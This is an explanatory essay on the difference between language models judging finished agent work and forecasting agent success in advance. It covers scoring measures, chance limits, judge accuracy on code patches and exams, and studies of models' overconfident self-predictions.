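# Why judging an answer differs from predicting whether an agent will succeed

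## Judging an answer and predicting success are different questions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of their work as agents. An agent is a language model together with the software (the scaffold) that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as opening files, running commands, reading the results and trying again. People who give work to agents want to know how far they can rely on the result, but they often can't check all of it, so they ask a language model for help. They can show the model a finished piece of work and ask whether it is correct, which makes the model a judge. Or they can describe a task and an agent before the agent starts, and ask how likely the agent is to succeed. Whatever provides that probability, whether a model, a person or a formula, is a forecaster. A common claim is that capable models judge well and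 forecast badly. Testing this claim requires being clear about what each request demands and what score would count as good.

An engineer could ask a model "is this patch correct?", a patch being a proposed change to the code, or "will this agent fix the issue?". *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent on a small task from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues from Python software projects. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages made by the Paginator, a component of the website-building toolkit Django that splits long lists into pages. Both runs used the same model, the same scaffold and a setting that should make the model's choice of words deterministic. Their output matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 94th, one run went on to "search for" the Paginator and the other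 to "check" the source code. That difference led one run to search a single file with its first command and the other to search a whole directory. The run with the narrower search put new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other produced a working fix.

One of the two patches is correct and the other is not, so "Is this patch correct?" has a definite answer for each. The task and the agent were the same in both runs, so "Will this agent fix the issue?" has to get the same answer both times, and either yes or no would have been wrong for one of the runs.

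### The two questions as probabilities

The judge estimates

P(correct | task, answer)

which reads: the probability that the answer is correct, given the task and the answer. The forecaster estimates

P(success | task, agent)

Researchers have given this distinction several names. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used P(True) for the probability that a particular answer is correct and P(IK), short for "I know", for the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. They described P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the term "assessor" for a model that takes a system and a problem and estimates the probability of a result. The two questions can differ only slightly in wording. In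 *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a response correctly answers the prompt and, when they withheld the response, whether a named model "will respond correctly".

To see how the two probabilities connect, suppose agents submit only four different patches for a bug, and two of the patches work.

| Patch | Correct? | How often agent A submits it | How often agent B submits it |
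|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | no | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Agent A succeeds whenever it submits patch 1 or patch 2, so its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Agent B's is 0.8. In general:

P(success | task, agent) = the sum, over all possible answers, of P(answer | task, agent) × P(correct | task, answer)

This is the law of total probability plus the assumption that whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. Software tests satisfy this assumption because their results depend only on the patch. The last factor in the sum is exactly what a judge estimates. The factor before it is a model of the agent that describes how often this agent gives each answer to this task, and a judge doesn't need it. The "Correct?" column is the same for both agents, though B succeeds nearly three times as often as A.

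Forecasting therefore involves judging only in the sense that the right forecast depends partly on which possible answers are correct. A forecaster need not work through the sum term by term. Someone who has watched agent A fix this bug in 3 runs out of 10 can forecast 0.3 without reading any code. The answers were still judged, because the tests checked each of the ten, and counting the results accounts for how often the agent produces a correct one. This is why a track record (the list of tasks an agent has attempted, with the outcomes) is so useful to a forecaster.

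Forecasting isn't necessarily harder than judging, because errors of judgement can cancel in the sum. Someone who wrongly rejects patch 1 and wrongly accepts patch 4 makes two mistakes as a judge but still gets 0.3 for agent A.

### Measuring the answers

The pass rate is the share of an agent's attempts that succeed, on one task or over a set of tasks. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs has a pass rate of 0.3. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of cases, called the reference class, without using any information specific to the case being predicted. If agents have solved 35 of 100 similar tasks, those 100 tasks are the reference class and the base rate for the next one is 0.35.

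To see how the main scores work, suppose a judge or forecaster gave success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two attempts that succeeded, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that failed.

Discrimination is the ability to score successes above failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two successes and two failures among the four attempts make four pairs. The success scores higher in three of them and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75.

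The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Here the differences are 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 0.19. Always saying 0.5 would score 0.25. But that benchmark depends on the base rate. Van Dalen (2026) points out in *Risk prediction for individual patients* that when only 10% of cases have the outcome, someone who always says 10% scores 0.09 with no insight into any single case.

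A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the answers it rates 90% likely to be correct are correct. Four attempts are too few to test calibration, but they are enough to calculate overconfidence, which is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual rate when the difference is positive. Here it is 0.525 minus 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a much larger gap in reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex, which predicted 73% success on average for patches of which 35% worked. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used the same measure for forecasts, asking models for a probability of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks.

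A forecaster can have good discrimination with poor calibration, or the reverse. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how predictable models' scores are, notes that the AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving all four probabilities above leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but worsens the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5. A forecaster who gives every task the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

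### The part that is chance

Take an agent that solves a task in 3 runs of 10, and suppose that 0.3 is its true pass rate. A perfect judge sees each finished patch, says 1 for the three that work and 0 for the seven that do not, and has a Brier score of 0. A forecaster has to name a probability before the run. Call it q, and call the pass rate p. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

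The forecaster controls only the last term and can remove it by choosing q = p. That leaves 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the best expected score possible even for a forecaster who knows the pass rate exactly. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects 0.25. A forecaster can therefore improve on that uninformed answer by at most 0.04, while a judge can improve on it by 0.25.

A forecaster's AUROC also has a ceiling. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a pass rate of 0.7, the other half have a pass rate of 0.3, and a forecaster knows which are which. Then 70% of all successes come from the easier tasks, and 70% of all failures come from the harder ones. If we draw one success and one failure at random, there is a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 probability that the success comes from an easier task and the failure from a harder one, in which case the forecaster ranks them correctly. The reverse has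 a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the forecaster then ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 0.42, both come from tasks with the same pass rate, so the forecaster gives them the same number and the tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. No forecaster can beat that on these tasks without seeing some of the run itself, while a perfect judge reaches 1.

So a raw AUROC of 0.65 from a forecaster and 0.80 from a judge, on these tasks, would not show that the judge is better at its job. The forecaster has covered three quarters of the distance from guessing to its ceiling, and the judge three fifths. Anyone who compares the two abilities has to know the ceiling first. (The judge has one too if the tests are unreliable and return different verdicts on the same patch, but good tests keep it close to 1.)

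The forecaster's ceiling depends on how the pass rates are spread over the tasks. Medical statisticians have the same problem with risk scores for illness. Van Dalen simulated 100,000 people, assigned each a risk, and let each fall ill with exactly that probability, so the risk score was perfect by construction. Its AUROC was only 0.67 when the risks clustered around the middle in a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most lay near one end or the other. The corresponding Brier scores were 0.23, 0.17 and 0.10. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, had already warned against treating 0.83 as a general limit on calibrated predictions, since it follows only from the even spread. For any other spread, the limit has to be recalculated. *How accurate can genetic predictions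 be?* calculates it as shown above, from the distribution of true risks among those who fall ill and among those who do not.

For language models, the relevant quantity is how much outcomes still vary once the task and the agent are fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into variance between questions, which differ in difficulty, and variance between one model's answers to the same question. In the example with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.04 is between tasks and 0.21 is within them. The within-task variance equals the perfect forecaster's Brier score.

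In tests of real agents, variation within tasks makes up well below the 84% of the invented example, but its share is still far from zero. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 83 tasks in no run, 10 in every run and 35 in only some runs. Variation within tasks was 34% of the total, so the best possible Brier score is near 0.05. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 19.5% would score 0.16, so a good forecaster could improve on that a lot. The share is not necessarily smaller for stronger agents. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of tasks in programming the rules of games, the model Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 27.8% every time, which leaves about 35% with mixed outcomes. Those figures imply that variation within tasks was roughly 47% of the total.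 Bjarnason and colleagues found mixed outcomes over five attempts on 37% of tasks for one of their agents.

All of these are estimates, because nobody observes a pass rate directly. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used only one task, with 52 identical runs for each set-up, to show the spread of outcomes in detail.

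"Chance" here means whatever the task and the agent don't determine about the outcome, and it shrinks as a run goes on. Kaddour and colleagues therefore write the probability of success as conditional on an information state, which may include only the task and the code, or also part of the agent's run or the finished patch. Before the Paginator runs began, nothing distinguished them. After the first command, an observer could have seen that one was searching too narrowly. Once there is a patch to read, predicting success becomes judging the answer, and chance no longer limits how accurate the prediction can be.

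High pass rates need not reflect knowledge, either. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so the correct forecast is about 0.75 even if the model has no knowledge of composite numbers.

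### Questions that resemble these two

When a model estimates whether its own finished answer is correct, it is judging the answer rather than predicting its own success. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the answer's validity is an external fact, whoever proposed it. Because "confidence" can mean either this judgment or a forecast made before an attempt, readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

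Choosing the better of two answers differs from both judging an answer and predicting success, because a chooser can be right even when both answers are wrong. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) separates coverage from selection for an agent that produces several candidate answers and submits one. Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate is correct, and selection is the probability that the agent submits a correct candidate when there is one. The probability of success is their product. With coverage of 0.6 and selection of 0.9, the agent succeeds 54% of the time, and perfect selection would raise that only to 60%. Selection relies on judging the candidates, so a forecaster who sees only the task and the agent cannot help with it. Such a forecaster gives every attempt at a task the same probability, which makes their AUROC within that task exactly 0.5.

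A task's difficulty rating leaves out the agent's ability, which also affects the chance of success. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, accounts for both. In its simplest version, the probability of success is an S-shaped function of the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to coding agents and splits ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, the fitted chance of success on a task of median difficulty was 77% for the strongest tier of agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the weakest. A model could rank all 250 tasks in the benchmark correctly by difficulty and still be unable to tell which of these probabilities applies to a given agent.

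Forecasting an average benchmark score is much easier than forecasting single tasks, because chance largely averages out. Over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that each agent's scores on repeated single runs spanned only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though the outcomes on many individual tasks changed. In the example with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.3, someone could correctly predict the 50% average without being able to tell which tasks the agent is more likely to pass.

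### Two hard cases

A judge sometimes cannot check the answer. It may lack the knowledge or be unable to run the code, so it has to guess from other evidence. Suppose that 90% of working patches and 60% of broken ones look right to a judge. If the agent that wrote a patch has a pass rate of 0.3, a patch that looks right works with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. If the agent's pass rate is 0.8, that probability is 86%. The judge therefore needs to know the agent's pass rate, just as a forecaster does, and ignoring it is what psychologists call base-rate neglect.

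Xiao and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. They trained a model to judge multiple-choice answers by several language models, then trained it again without the name of the model that had answered. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, and its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. They suggest that the loss is small because the judge can often use its own knowledge of the subject on these exam questions, and that the name might matter more where such knowledge is scarce.

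The distinction still holds here because the judge and the forecaster estimate different things, even though their evidence overlaps. The judge's 39% concerns one patch that already works or fails, and the judge just doesn't know which. Running the tests would turn 39% into 0 or 1, but a forecaster could not learn from any test of that patch whether the agent's next attempt will succeed. The assumption behind the sum over answers also holds, since the author's identity doesn't affect whether the patch is correct, only what a judge who can't tell should believe about it.

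A forecaster might also begin by solving the task itself. Kaddour and colleagues let their forecasters read the code but not run or change it, because a forecaster that tried out solutions might anchor on its own partial attempt instead of reasoning about the task. Solving the task shows that a solution exists and perhaps what it looks like, which helps with judging an answer. It is evidence about the agent only as far as the agent resembles the forecaster. If a strong model fixes a bug in a minute, that is very little evidence about whether a weak agent will fix it.

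In the limiting case, the forecaster has the same model and scaffold as the agent, so its own attempt is one fair sample of what the agent does. If the pass rate is 0.3 and the forecaster predicts 1 after solving the task and 0 after failing, it will disagree with the agent's next run 42% of the time. Its expected Brier score is therefore 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. More attempts make the forecast better. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the true value of P(IK). A forecaster that runs the agent 30 times and counts the successes will come close to the best possible forecast, but it needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

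## How well language models judge finished answers

Developers increasingly use a language model to decide which of an agent's attempts succeeded. The model's accuracy depends mostly on the information it has. When recent models have a correct answer to compare against, they grade short answers about as reliably as people do. Without one, they become less accurate as the problems get harder. Three recent models that could read software patches but not run them typically accepted between 40% and 66% of the broken ones.

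### How a model judge works

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. In a simple example from *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders, the model is given a maths problem and a proposed solution, and must analyse them and end with a line giving its judgment, "Yes" or "No". Developers can add a reference answer, known to be correct, or a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. They can also ask for a score instead of a verdict. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the judge compares an answer with the reference and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. It does this twice, with the texts in different orders, because the order can affect the grade. The final score is the average divided by 4, so grades of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

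How well a judge agrees with people depends partly on the extra material it is given. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that listen to audio, built up a judge's prompt piece by piece and compared the judge's verdicts with people's. Adding a rubric for each question increased agreement the most, while adding web search changed it little.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A finished answer narrows what the judge must examine. The judge may be able to run it, compare it with something, or look for an error. A single error is enough to reject a proof, but accepting one is harder because every step has to be correct. An answer that is only a date or a name contains nothing to check, so a judge without a reference must already know the fact.

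### Grading against a reference answer

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models grade the same answers with and without a reference answer. The answers were to hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, which software can check for correctness. They measured how well the models' grades agreed with the software's using Scott's π, which corrects for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A version of Qwen3 about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference, so providing the reference helped far more than using the larger model.

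The same pattern appeared on college-level and graduate-level exam questions that people had graded by hand. When given a reference answer, several models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Without one, all the models did worse, and more than 80% of the two strongest models' errors were accepting wrong answers.

Later studies of other material found somewhat lower accuracy. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory, a judge given reference answers matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. The best judge in *L2-Bench* (2026) reached 91.1% accuracy on language-teaching tasks.

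A judge given a reference answer can still rely on its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference alone. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy at following that instruction fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. Relying on its own knowledge does little harm when the judge's beliefs are correct, but it can lead the judge to reject a correct answer that it mistakenly thinks is wrong.

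Comparing an answer with a reference can mislead when a question has several right answers, and Chandak and colleagues excluded such questions from their human-graded tests. Some tasks are also easier to check directly. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a judge without a reference only needs to find a loop, but a judge with one has to work out whether two networks have the same structure. More importantly, a reference is available only when someone already has the answer. These high scores therefore justify using models to mark exams, but they are weak evidence of how well a model can check work that nobody has done before.

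### Grading without a reference answer

If a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, it should do better on questions it can answer itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge*, using 11 judges that graded answers from three mostly weaker models. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most of the answers a judge accepts are right and it accepts most of the right ones. On college-level exam questions, judges scored 86% to 91% on the questions they had answered correctly themselves and 33% to 55% on the rest.

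Much of that gap comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. The weaker models usually fail the questions that the judge fails, so few of the answers to those questions are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever the question. Its F1 score is 0.90 if 80% of the answers are right but only 0.43 if 15% are. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly was only 0.13 to 0.29 on these exam questions. The share of answers the judges accepted was also 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right.

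*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, so its results don't depend on the mix of the two. The same 15 models wrote and judged the answers. Judges rejected more right answers as the problems got harder, partly because they tended to solve the problem first and compare the answer with their own solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's solution.

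A more capable judge helped a lot on problems of medium difficulty, but much less on hard maths problems, which the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time. On those hard problems, the judges' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. These were models from 2024 and 2025, so accuracy has probably risen since, but newer judges still have trouble with mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), 20 models graded solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and even the best did much worse than the expert graders.

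Experts also disagree with each other, which limits what these comparisons can show. On graph theory proofs in *GTBench* (2026), the judge's agreement with three experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, while agreement between two of the experts was 0.52 and 0.57. The judge still seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions that the experts caught. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, a judge agreed with people on 82.6% of rubric items, and the people agreed with each other on 79.3%. Results vary widely even within healthcare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges' scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

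### Judging agents' patches

Language models can judge some kinds of agent work well. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, three judges matched human labels 88% to 92% of the time and rarely disagreed with people about whether the task had succeeded. Software patches are much harder to judge, at least for a model that can't run them.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judges the patches that 35 agents had written for the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used different models and settings but the same family of scaffolds. Each judge saw the project's name, the issue and the patch. The project's tests determined the correct verdict.

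| Judge | Broken patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Working patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of working patches the judge accepts and the share of broken ones it accepts. In the pairs of agent versions that Li compared, each judge's median difference was between 0.19 and 0.38, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.69. A forecaster might score that low because of chance in the agent's runs, but this can't explain a judge's low score, because the judge evaluates a patch that is already finished.

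Faulty tests explain part of the result. Another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed a sample of patches with access to the maintainers' own fix. It disagreed with the test result for 23.4% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the estimated false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

All three judges were more likely to accept a broken patch if it came from a stronger agent, even among patches for the same issue. They accepted broken patches 21 to 26 points more often from the stronger half of the agents than from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight agents built on another scaffold, OpenHands. Zhou and colleagues had seen it in maths, where one judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They found that weak models make visible slips such as contradicting themselves, while strong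 models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Li also tested whether the agents' closing messages misled the judges and found no measurable effect on average.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, statisticians call its errors non-differential. Such errors shrink the measured gap between the versions but don't change which one scores higher. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of working patches and 40% of broken ones, and an upgrade raises the true pass rate from 40% to 60%. The judged pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, so a 20-point gain looks like a 10-point gain.

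Suppose instead that the new version still has a pass rate of 40%, but its broken patches are more convincing and the judge accepts half of them. Its judged pass rate is 66%, which wrongly suggests a 6-point improvement.

Li used each of the three judges to compare 20 pairs of versions. In 11 of the 60 comparisons (18.3%), the judge's verdicts led to a different conclusion from the tests about whether the new version was better, worse or too close to call. In eight of the 11, the verdicts showed an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in the other three they missed a real improvement.

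That is fewer disagreements than in Li's simulations, where a non-differential judge of the same accuracy disagreed with the tests about 32.7% of the time. The same was true of AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,106 runs by web agents that experts had labelled, where real judges disagreed with the experts in 32.2% of comparisons and simulated ones in 50.3%. Li attributes the web-agent result to the judges' bias running in the same direction as the true differences. A judge with this bias gets the comparison right more often partly because it is worse at spotting the stronger agent's failures. In the invented upgrade, if the judge accepts 50% of the new version's broken patches and the true pass rate rises to 60%, the judged rate is 74%. The apparent gain is then 14 points instead of 10, which is closer to the true 20.

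But the same bias can make judges see a gain where there is none. One change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its pass rate by 0.4 points, but two judges scored it as an improvement of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

A judge can also apply a different standard than the developer intended. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. By that measure, GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks, but when GPT-6 Sol judged the conversations, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in 31.7% of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation. The judge had a reason to object because its prompt asked whether the agent followed the policy,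 but the benchmark doesn't score compliance with this rule.

Developers might try to correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on the old version. In the invented example with no real improvement, they would subtract the 40% false acceptance rate from the new version's judged rate of 66%, then divide by 0.5, the difference between the old version's two acceptance rates. The result is 52%, so the correction increases the error from 6 points to 12. Across Li's 60 comparisons, it raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5.

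### When the model is better than its judge

A judge that grades by its own answers can rank models more accurate than itself in reverse order. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more right. The judge marks an answer as correct whenever it matches its own, so A scores 95 (the shared 80, plus 15 that A and the judge both get wrong) and B scores 85. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that this reversal happens whenever the models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some others.

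They also showed that a judge that usually agrees with experts can still score models inaccurately. MT-Bench, an older and widely used test of chatbots, reported 85% agreement between judges and experts. At that level, a judge can still put a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low, while leading models often differ by only a few points.

The usual remedy for a judge model's errors is to collect true labels for a small sample and use them to correct a large number of its verdicts. Dorner and colleagues showed that adding the verdicts makes each true label as informative as at most 1/(1 − ρ²) true labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers of the model being judged. In that case, the judge can at best double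 the value of the true labels, however many verdicts it gives.

The gain can be much smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 45% of its wrong ones. The judge is also right 90% of the time, but ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, is 0.18. An estimate from 100 true labels and unlimited verdicts is then about as precise as one from 121 true labels alone. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, the average gain was about 8%.

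The limit of two applies where judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge can run a good test, its verdicts can be far more accurate than the model's answers, and the limit no longer applies.

### Knowing which prompts go well

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with the true scores across prompts even if the judge can hardly tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 0.9 and 0.8, two answers to a hard prompt deserve 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge gives 1 to both answers to the easy prompt and 0 to both answers to the hard one. The correlation between its scores and the true ones is 0.99, but the scores can't be used to choose between answers to the same prompt because they are tied.

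*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference quality scores at 0.47, but choosing the answer it scored highest captured only 21.0% of the possible gain from always picking the best answer instead of a random one. For example, if four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74, and 21% of the possible gain would raise that to about 0.78.

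Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. These figures imply that ranking answers within prompts contributed about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and the rest came from recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. Someone who knew the average quality of the answers to each prompt could reach a correlation of 0.90 without reading any answers. Part of the judge's apparent skill at judging answers is therefore knowledge about prompts, which a forecaster also uses.

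The judge could tell answers apart better than its scores showed. It used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores in about two thirds of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg asked it which of two answers was better, the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. But when the judge had scored two answers equally and their reference scores differed, its choice between them was right 78.5% of the time.

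The same problem can affect right-or-wrong verdicts, because a judge that accepts answers to easy questions and rejects answers to hard ones will often be correct. Zhou and colleagues limited this by giving judges four right and four wrong answers to the same question wherever they could, so that knowing the question's difficulty didn't help.

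## How well language models predict success in advance

Information about which prompts tend to go well helps a judge somewhat, but it is almost all a forecaster has when it sees only the task. When language models predict their own success at programming tasks, their predictions usually rank the tasks better than chance but greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. Yet by late 2026 the best systems built on language models were forecasting elections, prices and other world events about as well as the best human forecasters. Much of this difference comes from the records that each kind of forecaster can use.

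### Single tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) to predict their success on short Python tasks, one at a time. The researchers told each model not to solve the problem, warned it that failing after predicting success would be a "very costly mistake", and asked for only a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate request. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before answering, because a model could have used it to solve the task first and then based its prediction on the result.

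Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception, since the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to tell the tasks apart better. Most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

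### Nine contracts

To test whether an overconfident model can learn from its failures, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. The model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The earlier contracts, submitted code, outcomes and running profit stayed in the prompt, and the researchers instructed the model to treat any accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

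The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so a forecaster needed to know only which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities. The researchers adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. Each trial had nine contracts, and the researchers ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of winnable and unwinnable contracts, so exactly half of all contracts were winnable.

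The expected profit per contract is

0.5 × (share of winnable contracts accepted − share of unwinnable contracts accepted)

Accepting everything or declining everything earns nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, but a model can earn more from the same ranking of contracts by requiring a higher estimated chance of success before it accepts. For example, if it accepts 95% of winnable contracts and 90% of unwinnable ones, it earns 2.5 cents per contract. If a higher threshold lowers those shares to 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents.

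The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. But no model's average forecast fell to 50%, even on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's profit of about zero means that it failed roughly half of the contracts it accepted, so it could have improved its average forecast by counting its own results. The high forecasts of more selective models are easier to explain, because those models received results only for the contracts they accepted. In the invented example, 70% of those would succeed, although only half of all the contracts on offer were winnable.

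Low profits could also come from bad decisions. To separate the two causes, Barkan and colleagues looked for a stated probability above which a model accepted a contract and below which it declined. A threshold that varied with the model's profit so far accounted for nearly all decisions. With equal stakes, a model that maximized expected profit would accept any contract above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, a pattern economists call risk aversion. At a threshold p, a chance p of gaining a dollar balances a chance 1 − p of losing one, so the dollar gained is worth (1 − p)/p times the dollar lost. At a threshold of 75%, it is worth a third as much. Risk aversion explains why a small drop in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts made it accept far fewer contracts.

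The researchers concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, which were too high. The main evidence is that the thresholds were consistent. The researchers also checked that each model's implied value for money rises with profit, but any threshold between 0 and 1 produces a rising curve, so the models would almost certainly have passed. If the conclusion is right, better forecasts alone would improve the decisions.

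### Forecasts during a task

Agents can revise a forecast as they work. In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. After every call, the model estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. As less of the outcome is left to chance, a good forecaster's AUROC should rise towards 1.

Most of the models did not get much better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail as they worked. Only four of the ten discriminated significantly better after submitting their patch than after their first tool call. Most OpenAI models improved step by step, while the Claude Sonnet models improved over the first few steps and then fell below their starting point. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went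 on to fail. All ten models were overconfident. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less so.

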